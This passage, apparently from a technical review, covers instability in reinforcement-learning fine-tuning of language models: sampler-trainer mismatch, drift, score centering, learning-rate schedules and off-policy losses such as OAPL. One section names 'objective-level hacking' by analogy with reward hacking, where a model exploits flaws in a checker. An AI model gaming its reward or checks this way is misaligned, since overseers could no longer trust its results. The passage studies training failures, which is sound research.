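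Two variants that limited the weights more strictly left the model worse than before training. A fixed cap of 1.13 on the ratio cut 4.3% of tokens, about as many as the new method's 3.8%, but Qwen1.5-MoE's average score fell from 28.9% before training to 8.9%. Raising the smallest weights as well as capping the largest reduced the score to 6.0%. The bias that these limits introduced ruined the model within 87 updates, although both should have been safe if variance were the only concern.

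## The view that the update rule compounds small biases

Tightly limited importance weights have little variance, so the two variants that ruined Qwen1.5-MoE must have failed through bias. In September 2026, Marek and Ryabinin explained collapse mainly through bias. They argue that mismatch adds a small push to every update, in a direction unrelated to which answers were correct. One such push is harmless, but after each update the sampler receives the trainer's new model weights, including the error, and the next update starts from those weights.

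### Drift and signal

Consider one position in a response. The sampler chooses the next token $v$ with probability $q_v$, while the trainer gives it probability $p_v$ and computes its score $s_v=\nabla_\theta\log p_v$. If $R$ is the reward that the finished response earns, the expected update at this position is the average of $R\,s_v$ over the sampler's choices. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

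$$\mathbb E_q[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb E_q[R]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_q(R,s)}_{\text{signal}},\qquad \bar s=\sum_v q_v s_v$$

The signal depends on which tokens go with higher rewards, so it contains all the useful information from the checker at this position. Drift depends on the rewards only through their average. It vanishes when $p=q$, because the average score $\bar s$ is then zero. Otherwise, $\bar s$ is the direction in which supervised training would move the trainer to imitate the sampler. With positive rewards, the update therefore moves the trainer toward copying the sampler's errors as well as toward tokens with higher rewards.

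Suppose the trainer gives token A a probability of 0.60 and token B 0.40, the sampler gives them 0.62 and 0.38, and every response gets a reward of 1. Before scaling by the learning rate, the update changes the two logits by (0.40, −0.40) when the sampler picks A and by (−0.60, 0.60) when it picks B. The average change in A's logit is $0.62\times0.40-0.38\times0.60=0.02$, and the average change in B's is −0.02. Because the reward never varies, the covariance is zero and the whole update is drift.

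If the sampler's probability for A stayed at 0.62, the trainer would reach 0.62 within a few updates and the push toward A would disappear. In a real system, however, the sampler receives the trainer's new weights. If its rounding always raises A's log-odds by the same amount, here 0.084, the sampler's probability for A stays above the trainer's and the push continues. With a learning rate of 1 on the logits, A's probability passes 0.9 after about 70 updates, even though A is no better than B.

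Real rewards can counteract this drift. With an average reward of 0.5, the drift in this example is 0.01, and the reward signal cancels it if A leads to a correct answer about 4 percentage points less often than B. Drift should therefore dominate mainly where the choice of token hardly affects the reward, as with "so" and "thus". This is probably the case for a large share of the tokens in a long response.

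The argument also depends on the sampler's bias persisting, since errors that changed sign from one update to the next would mostly cancel. Ke and colleagues found regular structure in rounding errors, which makes persistence plausible for at least some parts of the network.

### Why a group baseline leaves drift in place

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the drift completely when all rewards are equal. When they differ, the advantages still sum to zero over the group, but drift arises at individual positions, where the expected advantage usually isn't zero.

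A model that solves a problem half the time, with rewards of 1 and 0, has an average reward of 0.5. A good opening might raise its chance of success to 80%, giving an expected advantage of +0.3, while an early mistake might lower it to 10%, giving −0.4. If the next choice is between A and B from the example above and doesn't affect the answer, the drift on A's logit is $0.3\times0.02=0.006$ after the good opening and $-0.4\times0.02=-0.008$ after the mistake. The trainer moves towards the sampler in promising responses and away from it in failing ones. These shifts cancel only partly, because different tokens tend to appear in the two kinds of response.

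A baseline equal to the expected reward at each position would remove drift on average. PPO's value model is trained to predict this reward, but developers dropped value models because accurate ones were hard to train.

### A fixed teacher and one that follows the student

Supervised training tolerates far larger mismatches between the model that generated the text and the model being trained than reinforcement learning does. Developers routinely train a model on text from a different one, with no correction, and the training is stable. Policy-gradient training on a fixed set of rollouts, with rewards of 1 and 0, is equivalent to supervised training on the correct rollouts. Marek and Ryabinin therefore reasoned that reinforcement learning's sensitivity must come from one of the two remaining differences, the reward scheme or the changing sampler.

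They tested both with Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They created the mismatch by slightly perturbing the sampler's weights. The sampler stayed fixed in the offline runs and received the trainer's weights after every step in the online runs. Each combination was run with three random seeds.

| Rewards | Offline: sampler fixed | Online: sampler follows the trainer |
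|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | Stable | Least stable |
| Centred on the group average | Unstable | Most stable |
| 0 and −1 | Unstable | In between |

The order of the reward schemes reverses between offline and online training, which suggests two separate faults. Offline training fails with negative rewards because it can push the log-probability of a wrong answer down without limit. That can't explain the online result, where the scheme with no negative rewards did worst.

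Marek and Ryabinin attribute the online result to the sampler changing during training. With rewards of 1 and 0, online training also amounts to imitating the sampler's successful rollouts, so the sampler acts as the student's teacher. A student with a fixed teacher converges on it, errors included, and stops. But when the teacher is a biased copy of the student, it shifts with each update to the student, and whether the gap between them can close matters more than how large it is.

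The formula for drift predicts the same order. As the model improves, the average reward approaches 1 when rewards are 1 and 0, so drift gets stronger, but it approaches 0 when rewards are 0 and −1, so drift fades. However, uncentred rewards also make the gradient noisier, which is why REINFORCE uses a baseline, and this noise could account for some of the instability. A better test would remove drift and leave the rewards unchanged.

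### Score centering

The remedy is to subtract the average score from each token's score, replacing $s_v$ with $s_v-\bar s$. In the two-token example, the update for A becomes (0.38, −0.38) and the update for B becomes (−0.62, 0.62). These updates average to zero over the sampler's choices. The signal is unchanged because subtracting a constant doesn't change a covariance.

The centred updates match those that the sampler's own probabilities would give, since 0.38 is $1-0.62$. *Sampler Replay* (2026), a November follow-up, proves the general result that, with the full vocabulary, score centering has the same gradient as a policy-gradient loss that replaces the trainer's logits with the sampler's but still backpropagates through the trainer.

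Uncapped importance weights also remove drift, but capping them brings much of it back. Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the trainer gives it 0.06, as in the earlier table, and treat all other tokens as one. With a constant reward of 1, the uncorrected push on the rare token's logit is −0.050. Full importance weights reduce it to zero, but with a cap of 2 it is still −0.038. IcePop drops the token because its ratio is above 5, which makes the push −0.056, slightly stronger than with no correction. Score centering needs no cap because its correction is the same whichever token the sampler draws.

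The exact correction requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Qwen3 has about 152,000 tokens, so a batch of 1,024 rollouts with 32,000 tokens each would need 20 terabytes of storage. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the trainer's distribution, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Storing 128 tokens, or even 32, worked as well as the full version in all their settings. The approximation changed the running time by less than 1% with their own sampler, but they didn't measure the overhead in vLLM or SGLang.

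Score centering leaves the data off-policy. It measures the covariance between reward and score over the sampler's choices instead of the trainer's, and this difference matters more the further apart the two policies are. It can be combined with capped importance weights by weighting the scores and then subtracting the average weighted score.

### Tests under severe mismatch

Marek and Ryabinin applied each correction to the same algorithm, REINFORCE with group-centred rewards and one update per batch. They began with Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown and added a random offset, fixed for the whole run, to the sampler's weights. Runs collapsed earlier with larger offsets. DPPO failed at about step 160 with the smallest offset, step 80 with the middle one and step 20 with the largest. Truncated importance sampling survived the smallest offset but failed at about steps 180 and 40 with the other two. At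 the largest offset, only the runs with score centering were stable, whether or not they also used importance weights.

A fixed offset guarantees a persistent bias, which makes this test favourable to the theory. Quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits, is a more realistic test. With an 8-bit integer (INT8) sampler, score centering again did best, both alone and in combination. PPO and DAPO collapsed, as they had with the weight offsets.

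The methods ranked differently when the sampler lagged behind the trainer, receiving new weights only every 64 steps. PPO and DAPO did not collapse, and the best results came from combining score centering with truncated importance sampling or IcePop. Score centering alone did worse. This fits the theory, in which score centering and importance weights have different roles. After dozens of updates, the sampler's choices poorly predict the trainer's, and importance weights partly correct for that. PPO's clip was also designed to handle changes in the policy.

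The largest tests used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, trained on mathematical problems. With an FP8 sampler, even the uncorrected algorithm was stable for 800 steps and reached 58% accuracy on its training problems. The team then reduced the precision of the sampler's cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. With a 4-bit floating-point cache, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and truncated importance sampling reached 51%. With an INT8 sampler and a 4-bit integer (INT4) cache, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling reached 12%, and no other method reached 5%.

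Score centering's lead over truncated importance sampling, 30% to 12%, is unlikely to be luck, since it comes from four runs of the former and three of the latter. But both methods did far better with a more precise sampler, so there is little reason to choose the setting where this lead appeared. The competing methods also ran at their default settings, whereas the only thing to tune in score centering is how many probabilities to store.

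These results are good evidence that drift causes collapse when the mismatch is severe, because the correction changes one term of the update and, unlike a reward baseline, isn't designed to reduce noise. It is less certain that drift causes collapse in ordinary training. Under mild mismatch the best methods were indistinguishable within the available computing time, so Marek and Ryabinin used severe mismatch over hundreds of training steps, with short responses, as a stand-in for mild mismatch over long runs. The weight-offset tests support this substitution, since collapse came steadily later as the offset shrank. But the rewards also counteract the drift, so a small enough drift might settle into a harmless equilibrium instead of accumulating until the run fails.

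### The learning-rate account

Zhang and colleagues had argued in February 2026 that mismatch grows during training and that smaller updates can contain it. They emphasise noise more than bias. As a model masters its training problems, the true gradient should shrink, yet in their runs the gradient norm rose, which suggests that noise was taking over. Their argument for a lower learning rate uses a standard inequality from optimisation. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ limits how sharply the objective curves, $b$ is the bias of the gradient estimate and $V$ is its variance, then one update improves the expected reward by at least

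$$\eta\Big(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\|\nabla J\|^2+\eta(1-L\eta)\langle\nabla J,b\rangle-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\big(V+\|b\|^2\big)$$

For small $\eta$, the progress in the first term is proportional to $\eta$, and the penalty in the last term is proportional to $\eta^2$. Reducing the learning rate by a factor of 10 therefore slows progress by a factor of 10 but reduces the penalty by a factor of 100.

Keeping the learning rate low from the start would waste the early, stable part of training, so Zhang and colleagues time the cuts by the surge in response length. They start halving the rate at about 1.8 times the training step where the surge occurs, and stop when it reaches a tenth of its original value. They found that the factor of 1.8 worked for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, although the surge came earlier in the larger model. They justify using response length with a bound on the gradient error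 that grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length can multiply the error by nine. The number of passes through the data would not work as a signal, because a run on a quarter of the problems collapsed at a similar point in training.

In their setup, neither switching to FP16 nor masking tokens with large importance ratios prevented collapse, but adding their schedule to either one stabilised training. The FP16 result differs from what Qi and colleagues found. Truncated importance sampling prevented collapse by itself, and adding the schedule raised its accuracy.

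This account partly conflicts with the drift explanation. The middle term of the inequality, which contains the direct effect of bias, shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate $\eta$, as progress does. If drift were the whole problem, a lower learning rate would delay collapse, but the model would be no better when it collapsed. The scheduled runs can settle this only if they are long enough. On Qwen3-4B, the unscheduled run failed at about step 300. With the rate halved at step 204, the weights have moved about as far by step 400, so a scheduled run has to stay stable well past step 400 to be evidence against drift.

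The two accounts can also be combined. If noisy updates widen the gap between trainer and sampler, as Zhang and colleagues suspect, the wider gap then increases the drift.

### Objective-level hacking

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, presented at the ICML conference, start from a puzzle about this growing gap. Mismatch looks like a fixed property of the software, so why should it increase during training? They answer that mismatch changes what the algorithm optimises. When the sampler writes the text, the objective gains an extra term of approximately

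$$\Delta J\approx\sum_t\operatorname{Cov}_p\!\left(X_t,\ \frac{q_t}{p_t}\right)$$

where $X_t$ is the token's usual contribution to the GRPO objective, essentially its advantage times its lag ratio. Training can increase this term by making good answers rely on tokens to which the sampler gives more probability than the trainer does, and that widens the gap. Dong and colleagues call this *objective-level hacking*, by analogy with reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the checker.

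They tested the idea on Qwen3-30B-A3B with four updates per batch. They measured mismatch by how much the ratio of trainer to sampler probability varied across tokens. Truncated importance sampling, which changes the objective but not the software, slowed the growth of the mismatch but did not stop it. Surprisingly, tighter clipping made the mismatch grow faster, although even the tightest setting clipped fewer than 0.4% of tokens. The mismatch showed no such growth under GSPO, which clips whole responses.

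Dong and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on the stable GSPO runs, multiplying the weight of every token with a probability below 0.1 by 3, 2 or 1.2. In each case the mismatch began to grow, faster for larger multipliers, and performance deteriorated. Setting these weights to zero also made the mismatch grow, but using random weights with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 did not. The random weights disturbed individual tokens about as much as the multiplier of 1.2, so the difference is good evidence that bias drives the growth. It is weaker evidence about the noise in Zhang and colleagues' runs, because these random weights make the gradient only slightly noisier.

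Drift explains why such weights are harmful even when the sampler and trainer agree. Suppose both give A a probability of 0.95 and B 0.05, every response earns a reward of 1, and B gets triple weight. The average push on B's logit is $3\times0.05\times0.95-0.95\times0.05=0.095$, nearly five times the drift in the first example. The scores cancel only if each token counts in proportion to its probability under the trainer, and clips, masks and caps all change that proportion. This helps explain why remedies for mismatch sometimes speed up collapse.

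Dong and colleagues describe the process as a feedback loop in which mismatch distorts the objective and the distorted objective increases mismatch. In their runs, returning to an earlier checkpoint did not prevent collapse, which suggests that the damage builds up well before it becomes visible. The loop was much weaker in a dense 7-billion-parameter model, where mismatch rose from 0.0106 to 0.0108, than in the mixture-of-experts model, where it rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266. They don't claim to explain every collapse, and they list the model, data, sampler and hardware as other possible sources.

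### Stable FP8 runs and diverging BF16 runs

If drift accumulates, a run with a large mismatch may look stable because it is short, and even a small mismatch may make a long enough run fail. Marek and Ryabinin use this to reconcile two reports from 2026. In their summary, which simplifies both reports, an Nvidia team found FP8 sampling stable with only token-level importance weights, while Microsoft saw runs diverge despite sampling in BF16 and trying to minimise the mismatch.

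*FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) kept the trainer in BF16 and ran the sampler in FP8, with one update per batch and importance weights capped at 2. On Qwen3-8B-Base, this run closely followed a run that used BF16 for both. Without the weights, accuracy fell behind the BF16 run. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base also kept pace at first, but the mismatch between its sampler and trainer rose throughout.

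The same combination failed in a further experiment on the larger model, with a different trainer and larger batches. Its mismatch kept rising until about step 700, when the KL divergence jumped above 5 and accuracy fell sharply. A run with FP8 in both programs did not crash. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) likewise describes matched FP8 as an improvement over a mixed setup but warns of further sources of instability. Qiu and colleagues encountered one when they used a narrower-range version of FP8 for the gradients. The run collapsed after about 500 steps because gradients in the expert layers exceeded the format's range, an explanation that does not involve drift.

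The report on MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model from Microsoft AI (2026), says that small numerical discrepancies "would sometimes accumulate during training and cause a climb to diverge". ("Climb" is Microsoft's term for a long reinforcement learning run.) But it places these failures early in development, before the team introduced its main stability measures: BF16 in both programs, routing replay, and making the trainer ignore tokens that the sampler was not allowed to choose. Collapses became less frequent after these changes. The runs that diverged are therefore not clear examples of training failing even when the mismatch has been carefully minimised.

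Lag is another possible cause. Microsoft AI typically made five updates between synchronisations and accepted rollouts up to 40 updates old. The report does not separate the effects of lag and rounding.

Some of Microsoft's observations fit drift well. The sampler chose only among the most likely tokens, which together held 97% of the probability. If the trainer still gives the excluded tokens the remaining 3%, every positive reward lowers their probability. Microsoft found that training through these excluded tokens could make a run diverge within a few steps.

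Restarting from a checkpoint before a collapse often failed too, because the instability was already in the weights. The team recovered by taking a model from before reinforcement learning and training it with ordinary supervised learning on about a million successful rollouts from the failed run. In Marek and Ryabinin's terms, this replaces a moving teacher with a fixed one. This method also discards the damaged weights, so other theories would predict the same recovery.

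Accumulating drift is thus a reasonable explanation for Qiu and colleagues' late crash, perhaps a better one than Marek and Ryabinin's summary of that report suggests. But the number of steps can't be the only factor. Marek and Ryabinin's uncorrected run with an FP8 sampler lasted 800 steps on the same base model, longer than the Nvidia run that crashed with importance weights. The two setups also differed in optimiser, batch size and maximum response length, which was 1,024 tokens for Marek and Ryabinin and 20,000 at Nvidia. Two long runs with mild mismatch and full-length responses, one with score centering and one without, would test the explanation more directly.

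## The view that training should be off-policy by design

Exact matching, importance weights and score centering all treat the gap between sampler and trainer as a fault to remove or compensate for. Ritter and colleagues reject this view and propose OAPL (Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy), whose loss function doesn't assume that the data came from the model being trained. They object that importance weights add variance, and that changing the inference engine slows it down and still leaves policy lag. They also argue that the clips and masks that keep GRPO stable have moved it further and further from the theory behind it.

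### From a KL penalty to a regression

OAPL replaces the plain goal of maximising reward with a compromise between reward and staying close to the sampler:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

As before, $\mu$ is the sampler's policy. The *temperature* $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for a given distance from $\mu$. GRPO's optional KL penalty measures distance from the model at the start of training, but this one measures distance from the policy that generated the data, including the effects of its old weights and rounding errors.

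This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\mu(y)\,e^{(R(y)-V^*)/\beta},\qquad V^*=\beta\ln\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{R(y)/\beta}\big]$$

The best policy takes the sampler's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales them to sum to one. The *optimal value* $V^*$ does the rescaling, and it is a single number for each problem. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)}=R(y)-V^*$$

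This equation also shows why $\pi^*$ is optimal. If we use it to replace $R$, the objective becomes $V^*-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Almost everything in the logarithmic equation is available. The checker supplies $R$, and the sampler records $\mu$ as it writes. Only $V^*$ is missing, but since it is an average over the sampler's own responses, a group of $G$ rollouts gives an estimate:

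$$\hat V=\beta\ln\Big(\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G e^{R_i/\beta}\Big)$$

OAPL then treats the equation as a regression problem. It adjusts the trainer's policy until the left side matches the right side as closely as possible on the sampled responses:

$$\min_\pi\sum_x\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\mu(y_i)}-\big(R_i-\hat V\big)\Big)^2$$

The regression still includes the importance ratio of the whole response, but as a quantity to fit instead of a weight. This matters for long responses because the ratio can become very large. In the earlier example, small gaps over 10,000 tokens added up to a ratio of about 22,000. An importance weight would multiply the gradient by that amount, whereas the regression uses the logarithm, which is 10.

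The sampler writes rollouts into a buffer while the trainer minimises the loss on them. After $L$ updates, the sampler receives the trainer's weights and the system empties the buffer, because $\hat V$ is meaningful only for responses from a single policy. Neither program has to wait for the other between synchronisations, and the trainer never recomputes the old probabilities.

### One group, worked through

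For the four earlier rollouts on the addition problem, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives $\hat V=\ln\big((e+3)/4\big)=0.357$. The correct rollout has an advantage of 0.643 and each wrong one has −0.357, so the target ratios are $e^{0.643}=1.90$ and $e^{-0.357}=0.70$. If a quarter of the sampler's responses are correct, as in this group, the new probabilities still sum to one ($0.25\times1.90+0.75\times0.70=1$), and the success rate rises from 25% to about 48%.

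A lower temperature weakens the penalty on distance. At 0.1, $\hat V$ is 0.861 and the target ratios are about 4.0 for correct answers and 0.0002 for incorrect ones, so nearly all the probability moves to correct answers. $\hat V$ approaches the best reward in the group as the temperature approaches zero, and the group's average reward as the temperature grows.

The gradient of the loss moves the weights, up to a constant factor, in the direction

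$$\sum_i\Big(R_i-\hat V-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\mu(y_i)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$$

This is REINFORCE with an advantage that shrinks as the policy moves. At a temperature of 1, the correct rollout's advantage starts at 0.643 and reaches zero once the rollout is 1.90 times as likely under the trainer as under the sampler. If a large update overshoots to 2.5 times, the advantage becomes −0.27 and later updates bring the probability back down. PPO's clip can only set the gradient to zero in that situation. In a group whose rewards are all equal, $\hat V$ equals that reward and only the restoring term is left, so OAPL pulls the policy back towards the sampler, whereas GRPO would do nothing.

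But the experiments did not use this setting. Ritter and colleagues gave the two formulas different temperatures, following *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In the OAPL runs, the temperature was 1 in the value estimate and 0.001 in the regression. Brantley and colleagues chose a high temperature for the value to get a smoother estimate, and a low one for the regression to let the policy optimize reward more freely.

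A low temperature can make the value estimate far too low when successes are rare. If the sampler solves a problem 5% of the time, the true $V^*$ at a temperature of 0.1 is 0.70, but two-thirds of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct one and give an estimate of 0. At a temperature of 1, the true value is only 0.08, so an estimate of 0 is a small error.

Using separate temperatures makes the regression target unreachable. With the four rollouts above, the target log-ratio for the correct rollout is now $0.643/0.001=643$. Correct responses already hold a quarter of the probability, so their total can at most quadruple, and no policy can raise them all by a factor of $e^{643}$. The restoring term is also weak, since changing a response's log-probability by 100 changes its advantage by only 0.1. The method as run is therefore close to REINFORCE with an unusual baseline and a small restoring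 term, and the closed form above no longer describes its target. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026) derives a different target for this kind of loss and uses it to explain why OAPL needs the higher temperature for its advantages.

### Why the source of the data drops out

REINFORCE depends on its data source because it relies on gradients cancelling. At the best policy, individual responses still produce nonzero gradients, which sum to zero only if each response appears as often as the policy would write it. In the regression with a single temperature and an exact $V^*$, the best policy satisfies the logarithmic equation for every response separately, so every squared error is zero and the total stays zero however often each response appears.

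*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a closely related loss. The best policy is the loss's only minimiser, whether the data is fresh or old, provided that the sampler, the reference model and the trained policy all give nonzero probability to the same responses. In a small simulation in the same paper, an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty, trained on old data, settled on a policy other than the best one.

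A choice between two tokens shows what goes wrong. Suppose the sampler always picks A and B equally often, A earns 1 and B earns 0, and the temperature is 1. The best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty gives A a probability of $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. A policy gradient with an average-reward baseline raises A's logit by a constant 0.25, because A always makes up half of the old data. The gradient of the KL penalty lowers the logit by $p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which never exceeds 0.224, so A's probability approaches 1. With fresh data, the increase would be $p(1-p)$ and would balance the penalty at exactly 73%. The regression stops at 73% with either kind of data.

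The theorem shows that the sampler doesn't affect the minimum of the loss with unlimited data. Training never reaches that minimum, so the sampler still affects what a real run learns. Many policies fit four sampled responses perfectly but behave very differently elsewhere. A network that shares its weights across all problems also can't reduce every error to zero, so its errors are smallest on the responses the sampler generates most often. The policy learns nothing from solutions that the sampler practically never generates.

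### Results in competition mathematics

Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a model that already reasons at length, on competition problems. They compared OAPL, which synchronised the sampler every 50 updates, with GRPO. The GRPO runs used the usual clipping range of 0.2, importance weights to correct for the gap between the inference engine and the trainer, and data at most one update old. The team ran each method three times, with eight rollouts per problem and responses of up to 16,384 tokens.

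OAPL scored higher than GRPO on AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BRUMO 2025 in *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, for $k$ of 1, 5 and 10. OAPL's training curves were also steadier, and its entropy did not collapse as GRPO's did. It still learned stably in a further run that synchronised only every 100 updates.

The tests with many attempts are more informative than the entropy curves. OAPL's advantage persisted with up to 256 attempts per problem on every benchmark except BRUMO, where both methods passed 90% by 64 attempts. Both methods also beat the starting model at every number of attempts, including 256, which is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent at problems it could already solve.

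These results are good evidence that a run can learn from data up to 100 updates old without importance weights. They are weaker evidence that OAPL is the better algorithm:

- The benchmark scores are each run's maximum over training, averaged over three runs. A run that peaked and then collapsed would keep its peak score, so the training curves are the better guide to stability.
- The team tried four combinations of OAPL's two temperatures and reported the best. They describe no similar search for GRPO.
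- The methods differ in their loss, their baseline, their use of length normalisation and how often the sampler changes. No run combined GRPO with a 50-update interval, or OAPL with a one-update lag.

The last gap matters most for explaining the result. Ritter and colleagues attribute the steady entropy to both the KL penalty and the infrequent synchronisation, but did not test them separately. Infrequent synchronisation could help for a reason unrelated to the regression. In Marek and Ryabinin's terms, the sampler is a fixed teacher for 50 updates at a time, so numerical errors can pass from the trainer to the sampler and back only a fiftieth as often.

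### Results with a lag of 400 updates

The coding experiment went much further off-policy. Its target was DeepCoder, an open 14-billion-parameter model trained with a modified version of GRPO. Ritter and colleagues started from the same base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and sampled eight responses to every problem in DeepCoder's training set. They discarded the problems without a correct response and trained on the rest for one pass of about 400 updates, with no synchronisation. The improved model then wrote new responses to 4,000 of the problems, and the team trained on those for four passes.

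So the sampler changed only once during the run, and the second round used each response four times. The Qwen team's experiments with lag did not include such reuse of data.

On 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the OAPL model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder at every number of attempts measured. It was trained on about 200,000 responses, against about 650,000 for DeepCoder. DeepCoder's early responses had a tighter length limit, but even counting each of those as half a response, its total is about 580,000, nearly three times OAPL's. Generating responses usually takes far more compute than updating the model, so a saving of this size would be valuable.

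The comparison has weaknesses, which the paper mostly discloses. The team tested the checkpoints from all four passes of the second round on LiveCodeBench and reported the best one, which favours OAPL somewhat. They also couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, and OAPL matched the lower score they measured themselves. Others have reported the same difficulty, so the published figure may be too high, but the discrepancy leaves open which model is better. DeepCoder was also a finished product, not a control run. Its developers may have trained it longer than necessary, and a GRPO run designed to save samples might have closed part of the gap.

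Databricks, where some of OAPL's developers work, has since used the method on a larger model. *KARL* (2026) describes search agents built on GLM 4.5 Air, a mixture-of-experts model. In each of two training rounds, the current model generated a large batch of rollouts and was then trained on them by regression. On BrowseComp-Plus, which requires finding an entity that meets several conditions, the score rose from 44.7 to 58.5. On TREC-Biogen, which requires biomedical reports, it rose from 66.0 to 80.2. The average over four search tasks outside the training data rose less, from 51.2 to 53.7.

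The team did not use importance weights, delete off-policy data or replay the sampler's choice of experts. In several of the GRPO experiments described earlier, mixture-of-experts models collapsed without such measures. KARL shows that a run can be useful without them, but it does not show that the regression loss is the reason, because the report includes no GRPO run under the same conditions. Training also lasted only two or three rounds, so the sampler's errors had very few opportunities to accumulate.

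### Relatives of OAPL

Several other methods fit the same closed-form solution and differ mainly in how they handle $V^*$, which nobody can compute exactly. The oldest of those compared here is REBEL, which Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) designed as a simpler replacement for PPO. Brantley and colleagues introduced A\*-PO, from which OAPL developed directly, and Tang and colleagues introduced AGRO. The developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models used another variant, which *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analysed in detail.

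| Method | Treatment of the optimal value | Reference model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | Cancels it by comparing two responses | Previous policy | One fresh response and one fresh or old |
| A\*-PO | Estimates it once per problem, before training | Starting model | Fresh, one response per problem |
| AGRO | Uses the group's average of reward minus penalty | Usually the starting model | Fresh or old |
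| Kimi's objective | Uses the group's average reward | Previous policy | Large batches that age during training |
| OAPL | Estimates it from each group | The sampler | Old |

$V^*$ is the same for every response to a problem, so REBEL removes it by subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another. In the example at a temperature of 1, the correct rollout's target ratio must be $e=2.72$ times that of a wrong one, which agrees with the ratios of 1.90 and 0.70. However, the trainer has to hold both responses in memory together. When Brantley and colleagues trained with a context of 16,384 tokens, they left REBEL out because it ran out of memory.

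A\*-PO estimates the value from eight responses by the starting model, then trains on a single fresh rollout per problem. After training on a set of competition problems, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters solved 76.2% of MATH500 with A\*-PO, 73.2% with GRPO and 74.4% with PPO. Training took 11 hours with A\*-PO, compared with about 20 for each of the other methods. GRPO used groups of only two rollouts in this test, which gives a noisy baseline. More importantly, the data were fresh, so the test didn't measure the effect of lag. OAPL added the idea that the same loss should tolerate old data, and made the sampler the reference.

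AGRO uses the logarithmic equation in another way. At the best policy, the reward minus $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, is the same for every response to a given prompt. AGRO therefore minimises the variance of this quantity within each group, using the group's average in place of $V^*$. Tang and colleagues report better results than their baselines on mathematical problems, with both fresh and old data.

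Kimi's objective uses the average reward in place of $V^*$. This approximation is accurate at high temperatures but not at low ones. In the example at a temperature of 0.1, the average reward is 0.25 and $V^*$ is 0.861. The probabilities implied by the resulting targets would sum to far more than one, so the regression can only approximate them. Xu and colleagues found that its solution equals that of the original problem with an added penalty on the *chi-squared divergence*, the average squared distance of the ratio $\pi/\mu$ from 1. For the example, their formula gives ratios of about 3.8 for correct responses and 0.07 for wrong ones, compared with 4.0 and 0.0002 without the added penalty. The policy therefore boosts correct responses nearly as much but suppresses wrong ones hundreds of times less.

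This caution seems to help. Xu and colleagues trained with 16 updates per batch of rollouts and compared average scores on AIME 2024 and 2025. With Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO and GSPO, which clips whole responses, both reached 13.8%, while Kimi's objective, a regression on stale data, reached between 17.6% and 19.6% depending on the temperature. An ordinary policy gradient with zero lag reached 18.5%, but took about four and a half times as long per token because it couldn't generate in large batches. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, GRPO scored 32.2%, while GSPO and Kimi's objective at its better temperature both scored 44.0%. Kimi's objective therefore clearly beat GRPO on both models, but beat GSPO only on the smaller one.

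The same study tested the version that follows from OAPL's derivation, which estimates $V^*$ from the group at the regression's own temperature. This version was highly unstable, even at much higher temperatures than Kimi's objective needed. Xu and colleagues attribute the instability to errors in the estimate when successes are rare and groups are small. OAPL avoids this by estimating the value at a temperature of 1, where the estimate in the example is 0.357, not far from the average of 0.25. So in practice OAPL is closer to Kimi's objective than the two derivations suggest.

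### An off-policy reading of group-relative REINFORCE

The closeness of a loss designed for old data to REINFORCE suggests that REINFORCE may never have needed fresh data as much as its textbook derivation implies. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, ICLR 2026) argues this. Yao, Chen and colleagues are a different team from Yao, Liu and colleagues, who publicised the gap between sampler and trainer. Group-relative REINFORCE is the paper's name for the version that subtracts the group's average reward, which is GRPO without its clipping, importance ratios and divisions.

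Their derivation begins with the same KL-penalised objective, using the current policy $\pi_t$ as the reference and $\tau$ for the temperature. For each of the $K$ responses in a group, define

$$a_i=R_i-\tau\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_t(y_i)}$$

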